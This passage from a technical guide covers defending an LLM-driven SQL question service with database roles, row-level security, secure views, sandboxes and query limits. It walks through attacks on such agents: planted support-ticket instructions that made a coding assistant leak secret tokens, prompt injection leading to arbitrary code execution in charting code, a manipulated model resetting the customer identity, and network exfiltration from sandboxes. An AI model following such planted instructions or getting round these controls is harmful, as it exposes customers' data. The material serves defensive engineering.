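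SLayer's *Row-Level Security (Forced Column Filter)* describes a product that filters every underlying table containing a given column, such as the customer number, including tables inside joins and subqueries. The model cannot switch the filter off. A developer still has to decide what happens to tables that lack the column.

### Rules about the records behind each result

The nested rewrite gives each customer only her own rows. That is too strict for a question such as how many people bought a certain novel, which the shop may be willing to answer if the count doesn't identify anyone. The policy for that question is about how the query combines rows.

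Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, let developers write such policies. Each one applies to the provenance of a result row, meaning the stored rows that the database used to produce it. In their notation, a bookshop policy that every figure about orders must draw on at least ten customers would look like this:

```
SOURCE orders
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT orders.customer_id) >= 10
ON FAIL REMOVE
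```

Recording the full provenance of every result is expensive. In their tests, one existing method made two queries between 20 and 750 times slower. Their software, Passant, instead rewrites the query so that the database calculates only the figure the policy needs, alongside the answer. If the model asks how many copies of each book the shop has sold, the rewritten query has this form:

```sql
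SELECT book_id, sold
FROM (
  SELECT book_id,
         COUNT(*) AS sold,
         COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) AS buyers
  FROM orders
  GROUP BY book_id
) AS checked
WHERE buyers >= 10;
```

The inner query counts the buyers of each book, and the last line removes books with fewer than ten. The outer query drops the count, so the customer never sees it. If the model writes a plain list of orders, each result row comes from one customer, so the policy removes every row.

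An attacker might try to get around the rule by joining the orders table to itself, so that one person's orders appear alongside everyone else's. Passant applies the policy to each mention of the table, and the result must satisfy the policy for all of them.

Passant supports joins, grouping, unions, outer joins, and conditions with IN or EXISTS. It does not yet support negation (such as a query for books that nobody has bought), recursive queries or window functions. A public service would have to refuse those queries, because running them unchecked would give attackers a way around the policy.

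Summers and Wu measured the overhead with TPC-H, a standard set of business queries. On the DuckDB database, it was below 10% for every query they ran except one, whose EXISTS condition Passant had to turn into a slower join. Averaged over the queries, it was close to zero on all five database systems they tested. Their test policy removed no rows, which they argue gives the highest overhead, since removing rows saves work later. But the policy only checked the highest value in one column. The bookshop's rule counts different customers, so the database has to store which ones it has already seen, and this may add more overhead.

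In another test, Passant and GPT-5.2 each checked 1,000 updates that moved records from one status to another, 30% of which were not allowed. Both made the right decision every time, but Passant was about 100 times faster. The test included no attacker, so it favours the language model.

A rule of this kind checks how many customers are behind a figure, but not how much each contributes to it. If a book has ten buyers, the date of its latest order passes the check even though it describes one person's purchase.

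## Access rules enforced by the database

The database's own access rules apply to each query as the database runs it, after it has worked out which table every name refers to. A checker outside the database instead has to predict how the database will interpret each query, and its most serious failures come from wrong predictions. The database's rules also cover queries that bypass the checker, such as those from a second tool that shares the account.

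### An account that can read only what the service needs

PostgreSQL calls an account a role. The bookshop's developer can create one for the question service and let it read named columns only:

```sql
CREATE ROLE question_service LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON books TO question_service;
GRANT SELECT (book_id, review_text) ON reviews TO question_service;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, book_id, order_date, status)
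  ON orders TO question_service;
```

The role cannot change data, and it has no permission on the customers table, so no query the model writes can return an address. Because the developer left out the column that identifies the reviewer, `SELECT * FROM reviews` fails with a "permission denied" error, while a query that names only the two permitted columns works. The prompt should therefore list the permitted columns. Column permissions apply to filters as well as output, so an attacker cannot work out a hidden value by filtering on it.

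A new role still has some access the developer never granted. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role call any stored function, and a function can run with the permissions of the developer who owns it. If the shop has such a function to look up a customer's address, the question service can call it. Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views* therefore recommends limiting the role to the functions and objects the application needs.

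### Row-level security and the customer's identity

These grants still let customer 5 read customer 6's orders. Row-level security closes that gap by attaching a condition to the table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO question_service
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database evaluates a policy's condition for each row before any condition from the user's query, except for functions guaranteed not to leak information. Once a developer enables row-level security on a table, an ordinary role with no policy sees no rows. A second policy can weaken the first, because PostgreSQL joins policies with OR unless the developer marks them as restrictive.

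The policy compares each order with `app.customer_id`, a setting that the application fills in. The customer number reaches it in five steps:

1. Customer 5 logs in, and the website gives her browser a random session token.
2. The browser sends the token with each question, and the application looks up which customer it belongs to.
3. The application starts a transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as a unit, and sets `app.customer_id` to 5.
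4. The database runs the generated query and applies the policy.
5. The transaction ends, and the setting goes back to its old value.

In SQL, the last three steps look like this:

```sql
BEGIN READ ONLY;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = '5';
-- the generated query runs here
COMMIT;
```

Web applications usually keep a pool of open connections and reuse them for different requests. Without the word LOCAL, the number 5 would stay on the connection, and the next customer to use it could see customer 5's orders. If the application doesn't set a number, the policy raises an error and the query returns nothing.

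### When the query can change the identity

The model never handles the customer number in these steps, but its query runs in the session where the number is set, and any PostgreSQL role can change this kind of setting. A manipulated model could set the number to 6 and read customer 6's orders, and the policy would allow it. Banning SET statements is not enough, because a built-in function can change the setting from inside a SELECT.

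Some applications instead log in with a powerful account and switch to a restricted role before they run the query. This is just as weak because, according to PostgreSQL's *SET_ROLE*, any user can run the commands that undo the switch and restore the original login's permissions. The application should log in as the restricted role, so that undoing a switch gives no extra permissions.

| How the database learns who is asking | Can a generated query change it? |
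|---|---|
| A separate database login for each customer | No, unless the login has permission to switch to other roles |
| A powerful login that switches to a restricted role | Yes |
| A shared restricted login and a setting | Yes, unless something outside the query prevents it |
| A shared restricted login and a value passed to a parameterised secure view | No, if the application makes the call |

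Separate logins are secure but awkward with 100,000 customers. A shop that keeps the customer number in a setting instead can add the checker described in the previous section, which accepts only one SELECT statement and only listed functions. The shop can also store a cryptographic signature next to the customer number and have the policy verify it, since the model could not produce the signature for customer 6.

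### Parameterised secure views

A view can apply the same condition as a policy, and the developer can give the role access to the view instead of the table. A plain PostgreSQL view is unsafe for this purpose. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* explains that the query planner may schedule a fast function from the user's query before the view's own filter, so the function receives rows the user should never see. Adding `security_barrier` to the view makes the database finish filtering before it passes values to any function that might leak them.

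Google's managed databases, AlloyDB and Cloud SQL, add a parameter for the user's identity. The bookshop's version for PostgreSQL would be:

```sql
CREATE VIEW my_orders WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT order_id, book_id, order_date, status
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $@app_customer_id;

GRANT SELECT ON my_orders TO question_service;
REVOKE ALL PRIVILEGES ON orders FROM question_service;
```

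The application then passes the model's SQL and the customer number to a function as two separate values:

```sql
SELECT * FROM parameterized_views.execute_parameterized_query(
  query        => :generated_sql,
  param_names  => ARRAY['app_customer_id'],
  param_values => ARRAY[:me]
);
```

While the function runs the query, it rejects SET, EXPLAIN and every command that writes data or changes tables. It also rejects calls to itself, so a generated query cannot start a second query as customer 6. It blocks extensions that open a new background session, since that session would not be subject to these restrictions.

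These protections depend on the application making the outer call. If the application sent the model's text straight to the database, the text could contain the same call with a different customer number. The application must also bind `:generated_sql` as a value, like any other untrusted text.

The MySQL version needs more care. Google Cloud's *Overview of parameterized secure views in Cloud SQL* shows two ways to supply the customer number. One puts it in a hint inside the SQL, so a model that writes the SQL could also write the hint. The other passes it to a stored procedure as a separate argument, and a public service should use that one.

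A developer can check the setup by logging in as the new role and trying to read the table directly. In Google Cloud's worked example, the database returns "permission denied", but the role can still read one customer's rows through the view.

### Accounts that skip the rules

Even correct policies don't apply to every account. PostgreSQL exempts superusers (unrestricted administrator accounts), any role with the BYPASSRLS attribute and, normally, the table's owner. Bytebase's *Common Postgres Row-Level-Security footguns* lists the owner exemption among the usual mistakes. Developers often connect the application through the account that created the tables, which is their owner. Every customer can then read every row, even though the policies show up in the database and no query fails.

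The command `ALTER TABLE orders FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` applies the row policies to the table's owner, but not to superusers or BYPASSRLS roles. PostgreSQL normally checks the tables behind a view against the permissions of the view's owner, so a view that the table's owner creates bypasses the row policies unless the developer marks it `security_invoker`.

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a test project hosted by Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Supabase offers a connector server that lets coding assistants run SQL. An attacker posing as a customer planted instructions in a support ticket. When a developer asked the assistant about recent tickets, it followed them, reading a table of secret tokens and copying the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker could see them. The project had row-level security, but the assistant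 connected through Supabase's service account, which bypasses it. A read-only account would have prevented the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket, but the assistant could still have read them.

In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, ran on a Supabase database without row-level security. Outsiders could read and change its data, including about 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. This exposure did not require an error by a language model. A service that let users query such a database through a language model would expose its data just as completely, and anyone could get the data by asking in plain language.

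The best test uses the service's real account. The developer sets the identity to a test customer, asks for all orders, and checks that only that customer's orders come back.

### Read-only roles, transactions and driver settings

Three different controls go by the name "read-only", and they differ in strength.

| Control | What applies it | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | the database, on every command | when an administrator grants more permissions |
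| Read-only transaction | the database, on every command in the transaction | when the transaction ends |
| Driver setting | the driver, the library that connects the application to the database, which requests read-only transactions | when a command runs outside those transactions |

*SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes an open-source text-to-SQL service that relies on a database setting to reject statements such as INSERT or DROP, even if the model writes them. Ijaz calls this setting a "hard boundary", and he is right that it is far more reliable than an instruction in the prompt.

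According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction blocks the usual commands that change data, tables or permissions. It still allows writes to temporary tables and "does not prevent all writes to disk". A session can make its transactions read-only by default, but an individual transaction can override this.

A read-only restriction is fairly firm within a single transaction. A PostgreSQL developer noted in a 2016 pgsql-docs message, *SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE affects SET TRANSACTION READ ONLY*, that PostgreSQL refuses to switch a transaction from read-only to read-write after its first query. The restriction lapses when the transaction ends. In 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog reported a flaw in a reference connector server for PostgreSQL that Anthropic had published. The server wrapped each query in a read-only transaction but accepted several statements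 at once, so an attacker could close the transaction and then write to the database with whatever permissions the account had.

Ijaz's list of safety mechanisms doesn't include a check that the model's text contains only one statement. His sample code connects as `postgres`, which is usually the superuser's name. If the read-only setting failed, nothing else would stop a write, and the setting doesn't restrict what the model can read. Connecting as a role like `question_service` would fix both problems. The read-only setting would then be a useful second layer, especially if an administrator later granted the role too many privileges.

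### Filtering the result or rejecting the query

Like the nested rewrite in the previous section, row-level security can make an answer false. Suppose 2% of the shop's million orders arrived late. Customer 5 has placed four orders, one of which was late. She asks how often the shop's parcels are late, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT AVG(CASE WHEN status = 'delayed' THEN 1.0 ELSE 0 END)
FROM orders;
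```

The database applies the policy, calculates the average over her four orders and returns 0.25. Nothing in the result shows that the other 999,996 orders were left out, so the model's answer is that a quarter of the shop's parcels are late.

Rizvi, Mendelzon, Sudarshan and Roy described this problem in their 2004 paper *Extending Query Rewriting Techniques for Fine-Grained Access Control*. They called silent filtering the Truman model, after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives in an artificial world without knowing it. In their alternative, the non-Truman model, the developer defines the views each user may see. The database runs a query unchanged if those views contain enough information to answer it, and rejects it otherwise.

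Under the non-Truman model, the database would reject the query above, because customer 5 can't calculate the shop's overall rate from her own orders. It would accept the same query with `WHERE customer_id = 5` added. If the shop also published a view of each book's average rating, the database would accept her query to calculate such an average from the reviews table, even though she has no permission to read individual ratings.

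No program can decide for every possible SQL query whether a set of views can answer it, so a practical system has to reject some harmless queries. A rejection can also reveal information about the stored data if the decision depends on that data. To control access to rows, mainstream databases therefore filter them instead of rejecting queries.

With PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting off, a query fails if a policy would filter its results. The developers intended this for backups, where missing rows would be disastrous. It is too broad for the bookshop to use for rejecting unauthorized queries, because it would also reject customer 5's questions about her own orders.

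Permissions offer a better approximation because they reject a forbidden query with an error, while policies filter out forbidden rows without one. In PostgreSQL's example of a password table, a user who tries to change a forbidden column gets an error, but one who tries to change another person's row gets no error and changes zero rows. If the question service has no permission on `orders` and can read only `my_orders`, a query on `orders` for the whole shop fails, and the model can then tell customer 5 that it only has access to her own orders. The model could still calculate 25% from `my_orders` and describe it as the shop's rate, although the view's name makes that mistake less likely.

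### What can still leak

Rewritten queries can reveal hidden rows in error messages. Security-barrier views and row-level security prevent this by letting only functions marked as leakproof run before the filter.

Timing is harder to control. A query may take longer when more hidden rows exist, and EXPLAIN's execution plan can reveal how common a value is. PostgreSQL's documentation says its barriers do not stop such inferences, and suggests that anyone seriously worried about them should probably not grant access at all. This is a good reason for the bookshop to keep home addresses entirely out of the service's reach instead of filtering them.

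Policies that read a second table can also briefly expose data. In PostgreSQL's example, an administrator lowers a user's access level and then stores a new secret. A query the user started just before the change can read the new secret because the policy still checks the old access level. The attack requires locking rows, which a role with only SELECT permission cannot do, so it matters mainly for assistants that can write to the database.

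The database can have flaws. In 2019, PostgreSQL's developers fixed one in which the planner's statistics, which contain samples of column values, could disclose rows that a policy protected. They fixed a related leak through statistics in August 2025 (CVE-2025-8713). In November 2024, they fixed a flaw that could make the database apply the wrong user's policy if it reused a query plan after a change of role (CVE-2024-10976). Applications that switch roles on shared connections were the most exposed to that flaw. All three flaws needed particular conditions, and an up-to-date server has the fixes.

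### What the rules cost in speed

Pradhan, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance in Databases*, compared the main ways of applying policies on PostgreSQL 18.2, using business rules they wrote for the tables of the TPC-H benchmark. One rule shows only order lines that belong to high-priority orders and well-stocked parts. The rules are far more complicated than a match on customer number, and the researchers note that a single equality condition like that usually adds no measurable delay.

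| Method | Running time | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security | the baseline | lowest for most queries |
| Views | faster than the baseline on several queries, about 3 times slower on one | often 2 to 4 times the baseline |
| Rewriting the query | faster on most queries, but two never finished within the time limit | often 2 to 4 times the baseline |

Rewriting worked best because it merged the policy into the query and simplified the combined query. However, the rewriting tool uses a language model. Anyone using it would have to verify that each rewritten query still contained the policy, or access would again depend on the model.

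Developers can also put a policy inside a function that hides its logic from the query planner. This reduces leaks and avoids endless loops when policies refer to each other, but it can be very slow. In one stress test, a policy in a function took about 55 times as long as the same policy written as visible conditions. The database could combine whole tables at once when the conditions were visible, but it had to call the function separately for each of 1.5 million rows.

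That figure is close to a worst case, since the policy contradicted itself and could never let a row through. In another test, with indexes on the columns that the policies used, the function version was faster by a factor of 5.75 or 8.62, depending on the order of the conditions. Indexes also let two queries finish that had timed out without them, but they slowed four others.

For the bookshop, an index on `customer_id` in the orders table is the obvious choice. PostgreSQL can use it safely because comparing two whole numbers for equality cannot leak anything. But many text operators are not marked leakproof, so when a search uses one on a protected table, PostgreSQL cannot use the matching index and has to check the rows one by one.

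### Assistants that change data

An assistant that cancels orders needs some permission to write, and row-level security can limit what it writes. A policy can test the row both before and after the change:

```sql
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON orders TO order_changes;

CREATE POLICY cancel_own ON orders
  FOR UPDATE TO order_changes
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int
         AND status = 'processing')
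  WITH CHECK (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int
         AND status = 'cancelled');
```

The role also needs permission to read orders and a reading policy like the earlier one. The only change it can then make is to cancel an order that belongs to this customer and hasn't shipped. A manipulated model might still cancel an order the customer wants to keep, so the application should ask her to confirm.

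Rules that involve several rows are harder to enforce. Suppose a customer may reserve at most five books. A program can count her reservations and add another if there are fewer than five. But if two requests arrive together, both may count four and both may add one, which leaves her with six.

Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested whether models check for rules that the database itself doesn't enforce. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write SQL for six changes to a university database, with five attempts per model at each change. Each change fell under such a rule, for example a limit of five students per adviser. When the prompt did not mention the rules, none of the 60 answers contained a check.

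The researchers then stated all six rules in the prompt. In 40 of the 60 trials, the model added a condition that made the command do nothing if it would break the rule. The command raised no error, so an assistant might tell the customer that her reservation had succeeded. In another 15, the model checked the rule first and raised an error if the command would break it, but a check alone fails when two requests arrive together. In some of these 15 it also added locks, a few of which blocked all other writes to whole tables. In four trials it included no check, and in one it returned nothing. In one of the 60, it used PostgreSQL's general solution, which is to run transactions as if one at a time and retry any that conflict.

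The study is small, and the researchers read the SQL to find likely errors instead of running it under load. But the tasks were ordinary and involved no attacker, so the results probably understate the risk for a public service.

Databases enforce some rules no matter who changes the data. A UNIQUE constraint can prevent a second refund for the same order, a CHECK constraint can forbid a negative price, and a foreign key can reject an order for a book that doesn't exist. These checks ignore row-level security so that the data stays consistent, but this leaks a little information. If email addresses must be unique, an attacker who can add a customer record learns from the error whether someone else already uses an address.

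For rules that span several rows, Kalumin and Deshpande propose constraint indexes, which keep a small summary in memory, such as the number of students each adviser has. A transaction locks the relevant entry until it ends, so if two requests for the same adviser arrive at once, one waits for the other. With 256 clients writing at once, the indexes were up to 2.41 times as fast as the best existing method that also gave correct results.

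The prototype works only if every write calls its functions. It does not intercept ordinary SQL, so a model that writes its own INSERT can bypass it. A shop can get the same protection today by putting the check, the lock and the change in one stored procedure and giving the assistant's role permission to run the procedure but not to write to the table.

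## Sandboxes, private copies and resource limits

Database permissions and row policies restrict SQL, but they do not apply to the Python programs that a model may write for charts and statistics. If customer 5 asks for a chart of her monthly spending, many systems have the model write such a program. The program should run in a sandbox, which limits what it can read, write, contact and consume.

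### Generated code without a sandbox

After running a query, Vanna, an open-source text-to-SQL library, asked a language model for code to chart the results with the Plotly library, then ran that code inside the application. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from the security company JFrog, describes how instructions in a user's question could reach the charting step and make the model write arbitrary Python, which the server then ran. A read-only database account would not have stopped this, because the harm came from the chart code.

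The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-5565. JFrog's *JFSA-2024-001034449* (2024) rates its severity 8.1 out of 10 and notes that Vanna drew charts by default. Another researcher found the flaw independently, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) identifies the lack of a sandbox as the root cause. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening the library, which left each developer to do the hardening.

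Other tools have made the same mistake. Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, had a spreadsheet agent that always let the model run Python on the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists version 1.8.0 as the fix. VulDB's *Submit #778270*, a report by an outside researcher, describes a similar weakness in PandasAI, a data-analysis library. The library's developers removed checks on dangerous code while moving to a sandbox, but did not turn the sandbox on by default.

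SQL can also lead to code execution, because some databases have commands that start programs on the database server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) describes this happening in Langroid's SQL agent when its database account had too many privileges. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-33324* describes it in SQLBot, a text-to-SQL system that ran generated queries without checking them. Both projects have released fixes. The same attack would fail under the `question_service` role from the previous section, because that role has no permission to start programs.

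### What enters the sandbox and what leaves it

For customer 5's chart, the application puts the model's program and a file of the rows her query returned into the sandbox. It leaves out the database password, the model provider's API key and her login token. If the program had the password, it could connect to the database and run its own queries, bypassing the SQL checker and the code that sets the customer number.

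The program also needs some memory, a temporary folder and a charting library that the developer installed in advance. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a hardened configuration in which the code has no administrator rights, cannot change the system's files, and has fixed resource limits. It also recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a reused sandbox can carry data from one user to the next. Operators can keep a pool of blank sandboxes running so that customers do not wait for one to start.

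Only one image file, below a size limit, should leave the sandbox. Plotly can produce an interactive web page instead, but that page contains JavaScript. If the bookshop displayed it as part of its own site, code written by the model would run in customer 5's browser while she was logged in.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox with only the necessary connections, and judge that it does not make the agent less useful. But they note that the sandbox does not prevent leaks through the analysis itself, since a chart can show anything the program has read. The application must therefore load only the rows customer 5 may see.

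A shop that needs only ordinary charts can avoid generated code. The model can fill in a small form with the chart type and the column for each axis, and the application's code can draw the chart. This applies the idea of an intermediate query language to charts, so only open-ended analysis needs the sandbox.

### What an attacker has to break

The main types of sandbox differ in how much they put between the generated code and the kernel of the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs request files, memory and network access from it through system calls.

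| Sandbox | What separates the code from the host | What an attacker must break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | restrictions that the host's kernel places on the program | the host's kernel | weakest separation |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | a program that handles the code's system calls itself | that program, then the host's kernel through the few calls the program may make | slower when code makes many system calls |
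| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | a separate kernel inside a simulated computer | the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the simulated computer | start-up time and memory |
| WebAssembly | a runtime that confines the code to its own memory and the functions the developer provides | the runtime, or a carelessly written function | Python libraries need WebAssembly versions |

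Containers are the weakest choice for code that strangers can influence, because one kernel flaw is enough for it to escape. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon's Lambda and Fargate run on Firecracker, as do the hosted sandboxes E2B and Vercel Sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is fast enough to give each job its own virtual machine.

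*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes WebAssembly engines as deterministic and memory-safe environments for untrusted code. Memory safety does not limit processor time or disk use, and *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) covers attacks on resource isolation. An attacker who breaks the runtime gains whatever permissions the runtime has on the host, so some operators would want to run it inside a second sandbox.

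The type of sandbox is only a rough guide to how secure a product is. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products at their default settings. They counted how many different system calls each product made to the host during a data-analysis task. They also checked how many of 14 kernel features exploited in past attacks could be reached from inside the sandbox.

| Product | Type | Different system calls | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
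|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | user-space kernel | 41 | 5 |
| E2B | small virtual machine | 13 | 7 |
| microsandbox | small virtual machine | 25 | 11 |
| Daytona | container | 62 | 11 |
| Arrakis | small virtual machine | 8 | 12 |

Their paper claims that every architectural measure clearly separates the types. The system-call counts support this, but on reachable features the container does as well as one virtual machine and better than another. Arrakis did worst partly because code inside it could reach the host feature for running virtual machines. But a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and an attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the monitor.

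The study assumes a single organisation running untrusted code on its own server. It leaves out attacks by one customer on another and leaks through shared processor hardware, both of which matter to a public service. Its findings on updates apply more widely. Developers of the underlying sandbox software usually had a fix ready when a flaw became public, but some products took more than 471 days to adopt a new version.

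### Outbound traffic

Code can steal data without escaping the sandbox if the sandbox allows outside network connections. Suppose planted text makes the model write a chart program that also sends customer 5's orders to an outside server. The program already has her rows, so isolating the sandbox more strongly from the host would not prevent the theft. Open network access also lets an attacker who types into the chat use the shop's server to probe internal systems.

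A chart program is safest with no network access at all, including the name lookups that turn a web address into a numeric one. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that data could leave ChatGPT's code containers through such lookups even though direct outbound requests were blocked. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026.

Letting a sandbox connect to a few trusted destinations makes it more useful but riskier. Willison (2026), in *26th January 2026*, found that ChatGPT's containers blocked general internet access but could install software packages through OpenAI's internal servers. In September, Check Point Research disclosed that containers belonging to different accounts could exchange data through a shared package service, which OpenAI has since retired, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack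 a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). Any service that two customers' sandboxes can both write to and read from can carry data between them. If the bookshop installs its charting library in advance, the sandbox doesn't need a package service.

Database servers also need a firewall that blocks outbound connections. SpecterOps' *Oops, I Weaponized the Database* (2026) shows that SQL Server 2025 can send data to outside addresses once an administrator enables that feature. The firewall still works if someone later grants the question service too many permissions.

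### A private copy for each customer

Row-level security leaves everyone's orders in the database and filters them for each query. A private copy is a disposable database that never contains other customers' rows. This directly implements a suggestion by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that the model should be unable to reach other users' data during a session.

For customer 5, the process has five steps:

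1. The application takes her customer number from the login.
2. It runs fixed queries, written by the developer, that fetch her orders from the main database.
3. It writes those rows into a new database inside a sandbox, using a small engine such as SQLite or DuckDB.
4. The model writes whatever SQL or Python it likes, and the sandbox runs it on the copy.
5. The application deletes the sandbox when the session ends.

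At worst, a query returns all of customer 5's orders to customer 5. It cannot remove a filter, because the copy has none, and changing the customer number has no effect. The copy also makes it much less risky for the SQL checker to mispredict how the database will interpret a query, which is the hardest part of its job. A badly written query slows down only customer 5's sandbox.

If the fixed query that copies the data lacked its condition on the customer number, it would load everyone's orders, so the shop should test the copying code as carefully as a row policy. The small engine also needs to run inside the sandbox, because SQLite can open other database files and DuckDB can read files and web addresses. An engine running directly on the application server could reach far more than the copy.

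Copies go out of date. If the application makes customer 5's copy at 10:00 and her parcel ships at 10:05, the model will still answer that it hasn't shipped. The application can reload the rows before each question, which takes little time for a few orders, or show when the copy was made next to the answer.

The size of a private copy depends on the customer. At 200 bytes per order, a reader with 50 orders needs 10 kilobytes, while a wholesaler with 5 million needs a gigabyte. For customers like the wholesaler, the shop could copy only the last year of orders, or use row rules in the shared database instead. Each copy also puts personal data in another place, so the shop has to make sure that deletion works and that backups exclude the copies.

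Questions about books also need shared reference data. A catalogue of 200,000 books at 500 bytes each takes 100 megabytes, so 1,000 simultaneous sessions would need 100 gigabytes if each had its own copy. The shop can instead prepare one catalogue file each night and let every sandbox read it. Sandboxes must not be able to write to that file, because one customer could leave text there for another. The shop must also treat everything in the file as public, so the developer should remove columns such as supplier prices. Questions that compare customer 5 with other customers need figures the shop has calculated in advance, and those figures may reveal something about individuals.

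Preloading, which Pedro and colleagues tested, is a simpler variant that puts the customer's data into the prompt. It suits short records because the application usually has to send the data again with every question. At 30 tokens per order, four orders take 120 tokens, but 5,000 take 150,000. A language model can also make mistakes adding up a long list, which a database would add exactly. Both preloading and private copies protect other customers only if the chatbot's account can no longer read the original tables.

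### Queries that exhaust the server

A model can overload the server by an honest mistake. Suppose the bookshop has 200,000 books and 2 million reviews, and the model forgets the condition that matches them:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM books, reviews;
```

The database has to form 200,000 × 2,000,000 = 400 billion pairs. If it handles 10 million pairs a second, the query takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. Ijaz limits results to 50 rows by default to keep runaway queries from exhausting memory, but a row cap doesn't stop this query because it returns only one row.

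Attackers can cause such queries on purpose. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) describes a question designed to make a model write a query that repeats one calculation an enormous number of times. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) warns that an attacker can ask for joins and totals that look plausible but consume far more resources than they should.

Several limits help, and each misses something.

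| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | one query that runs for hours | many queries that each finish just in time |
| Memory limit | large sorts and groupings | slow work that needs little memory, such as counting pairs |
| Cost estimate before running | joins that are obviously too large | queries whose cost the database underestimates |
| Quota per user | one customer who keeps asking | an attacker with many accounts |
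| Read replica, a copy of the database that only answers queries | slowing down the shop's checkout | overload of the question service itself |
| Token budget | long chains of model calls | one expensive query |

In PostgreSQL, the developer can set a time limit and a maximum number of simultaneous connections for the service's role:

```sql
ALTER ROLE question_service SET statement_timeout = '5s';
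ALTER ROLE question_service CONNECTION LIMIT 10;
```

A generated query could switch off the time limit for later queries on the same connection, because PostgreSQL lets any role change that setting. The application should therefore run its own timer and cancel slow queries from outside. The connection limit allows at most ten queries to run at once, but an attacker who keeps all ten connections busy shuts out honest customers.

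PostgreSQL's main memory setting applies separately to each sort or grouping. One query can contain many of these, so the setting does not cap the query's total memory. A private copy's memory is easier to limit because its sandbox has a fixed total.

### Estimating the cost before running a query

Databases can estimate how much work a query will take before running it. *CYGNET* (2026) uses these estimates for Neo4j, a database that stores networks of linked records. It rejects queries whose estimate exceeds a threshold and sends the model an error message that identifies the step responsible and suggests ways to reduce the work. The model can then try a less demanding query.

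Estimates are reliable for the count above, since the database keeps a rough row count for each table, but they are less reliable for filters. Without special statistics, PostgreSQL treats separate conditions as independent and multiplies the share of rows that each one matches. Suppose 1% of the 2 million reviews are in French and 1% are about French books. The estimate is 2,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 200 matches. If French reviews are always about French books, the true number is 20,000, which is 100 times higher, and later joins can multiply the error. An estimate can also miss the repeated calculation from 2022, because that query reads hardly any rows, but an allowlist of functions blocks it.

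*ODataX* (2025), which proposes cost estimates for web data services, adds that out-of-date statistics let resource-heavy queries through and block light ones. Attackers can submit queries close to the threshold to learn where the estimates are wrong. *ODataX* also warns that detailed cost breakdowns in error messages may reveal how the data is distributed. For a public service, this conflicts with CYGNET's helpful errors, because the model may repeat the numbers to the customer. The bookshop could tell the model only which step would use too many resources, without row counts.

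A study that *CYGNET* cites found that generated SQL cost more than three times as much with some models as with others on BigQuery, Google's cloud data warehouse. The difference comes from how the models normally write queries, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could add to the cost. It does suggest that a shop should retest its limits whenever it changes models.

### Quotas, replicas and token budgets

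The shop should limit each customer's database time rather than the number of questions, because a five-second join uses more of the database than a quick lookup. If each customer gets 60 seconds an hour, an attacker with 100 accounts can use 6,000 seconds an hour. That keeps fewer than two processor cores busy if each query uses one core. The shop can plan for that load, or give new accounts a smaller quota so that an attacker gains less by opening many.

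A read replica keeps the remaining load away from the database that takes orders. It still holds every customer's data, so it needs the same access rules. It also runs slightly behind the main database, and a long query can increase the delay, because PostgreSQL must either cancel the query or hold back the incoming changes.

None of these limits is designed for an agent that keeps running queries that each use few resources. *Data Agents Under Attack* describes agents that loosen a condition and join another table in each round with no rule for stopping, and agents that endlessly try to reconcile results from SQL and Python. For example, SQL's average skips missing values, while a Python program might count them as zeros, so the two figures would never match.

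Such loops are expensive because the model usually reads the whole conversation again in every round. If each round adds *a* tokens, the total after *n* rounds is:

```
tokens read = a × (1 + 2 + … + n) = a × n(n + 1) / 2
```

If each round adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads all earlier rounds, 10 rounds use 110,000 tokens and 40 rounds use 1.64 million, about 15 times as many. Providers often charge less for text the model has already read, but the total cost still grows faster than the number of rounds. The application should therefore cap both the rounds and the tokens for each question. When a question reaches a cap, the application itself should tell the customer that the answer is incomplete, because the model may present partial results as final.

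## Untrusted text in query results

Permissions, sandboxes and quotas limit what a query can read and consume, but they don't control the words inside the rows it returns. Suppose customer 5 asks what readers say about book 731, and the generated query fetches its 40 reviews:

```sql
SELECT review_text
FROM reviews
WHERE book_id = 731;
```

The query is allowed because reviews are public, but one of the 40 reviews is a stored injection. The database returns it like any other row, and the application adds it to the prompt with the rest.

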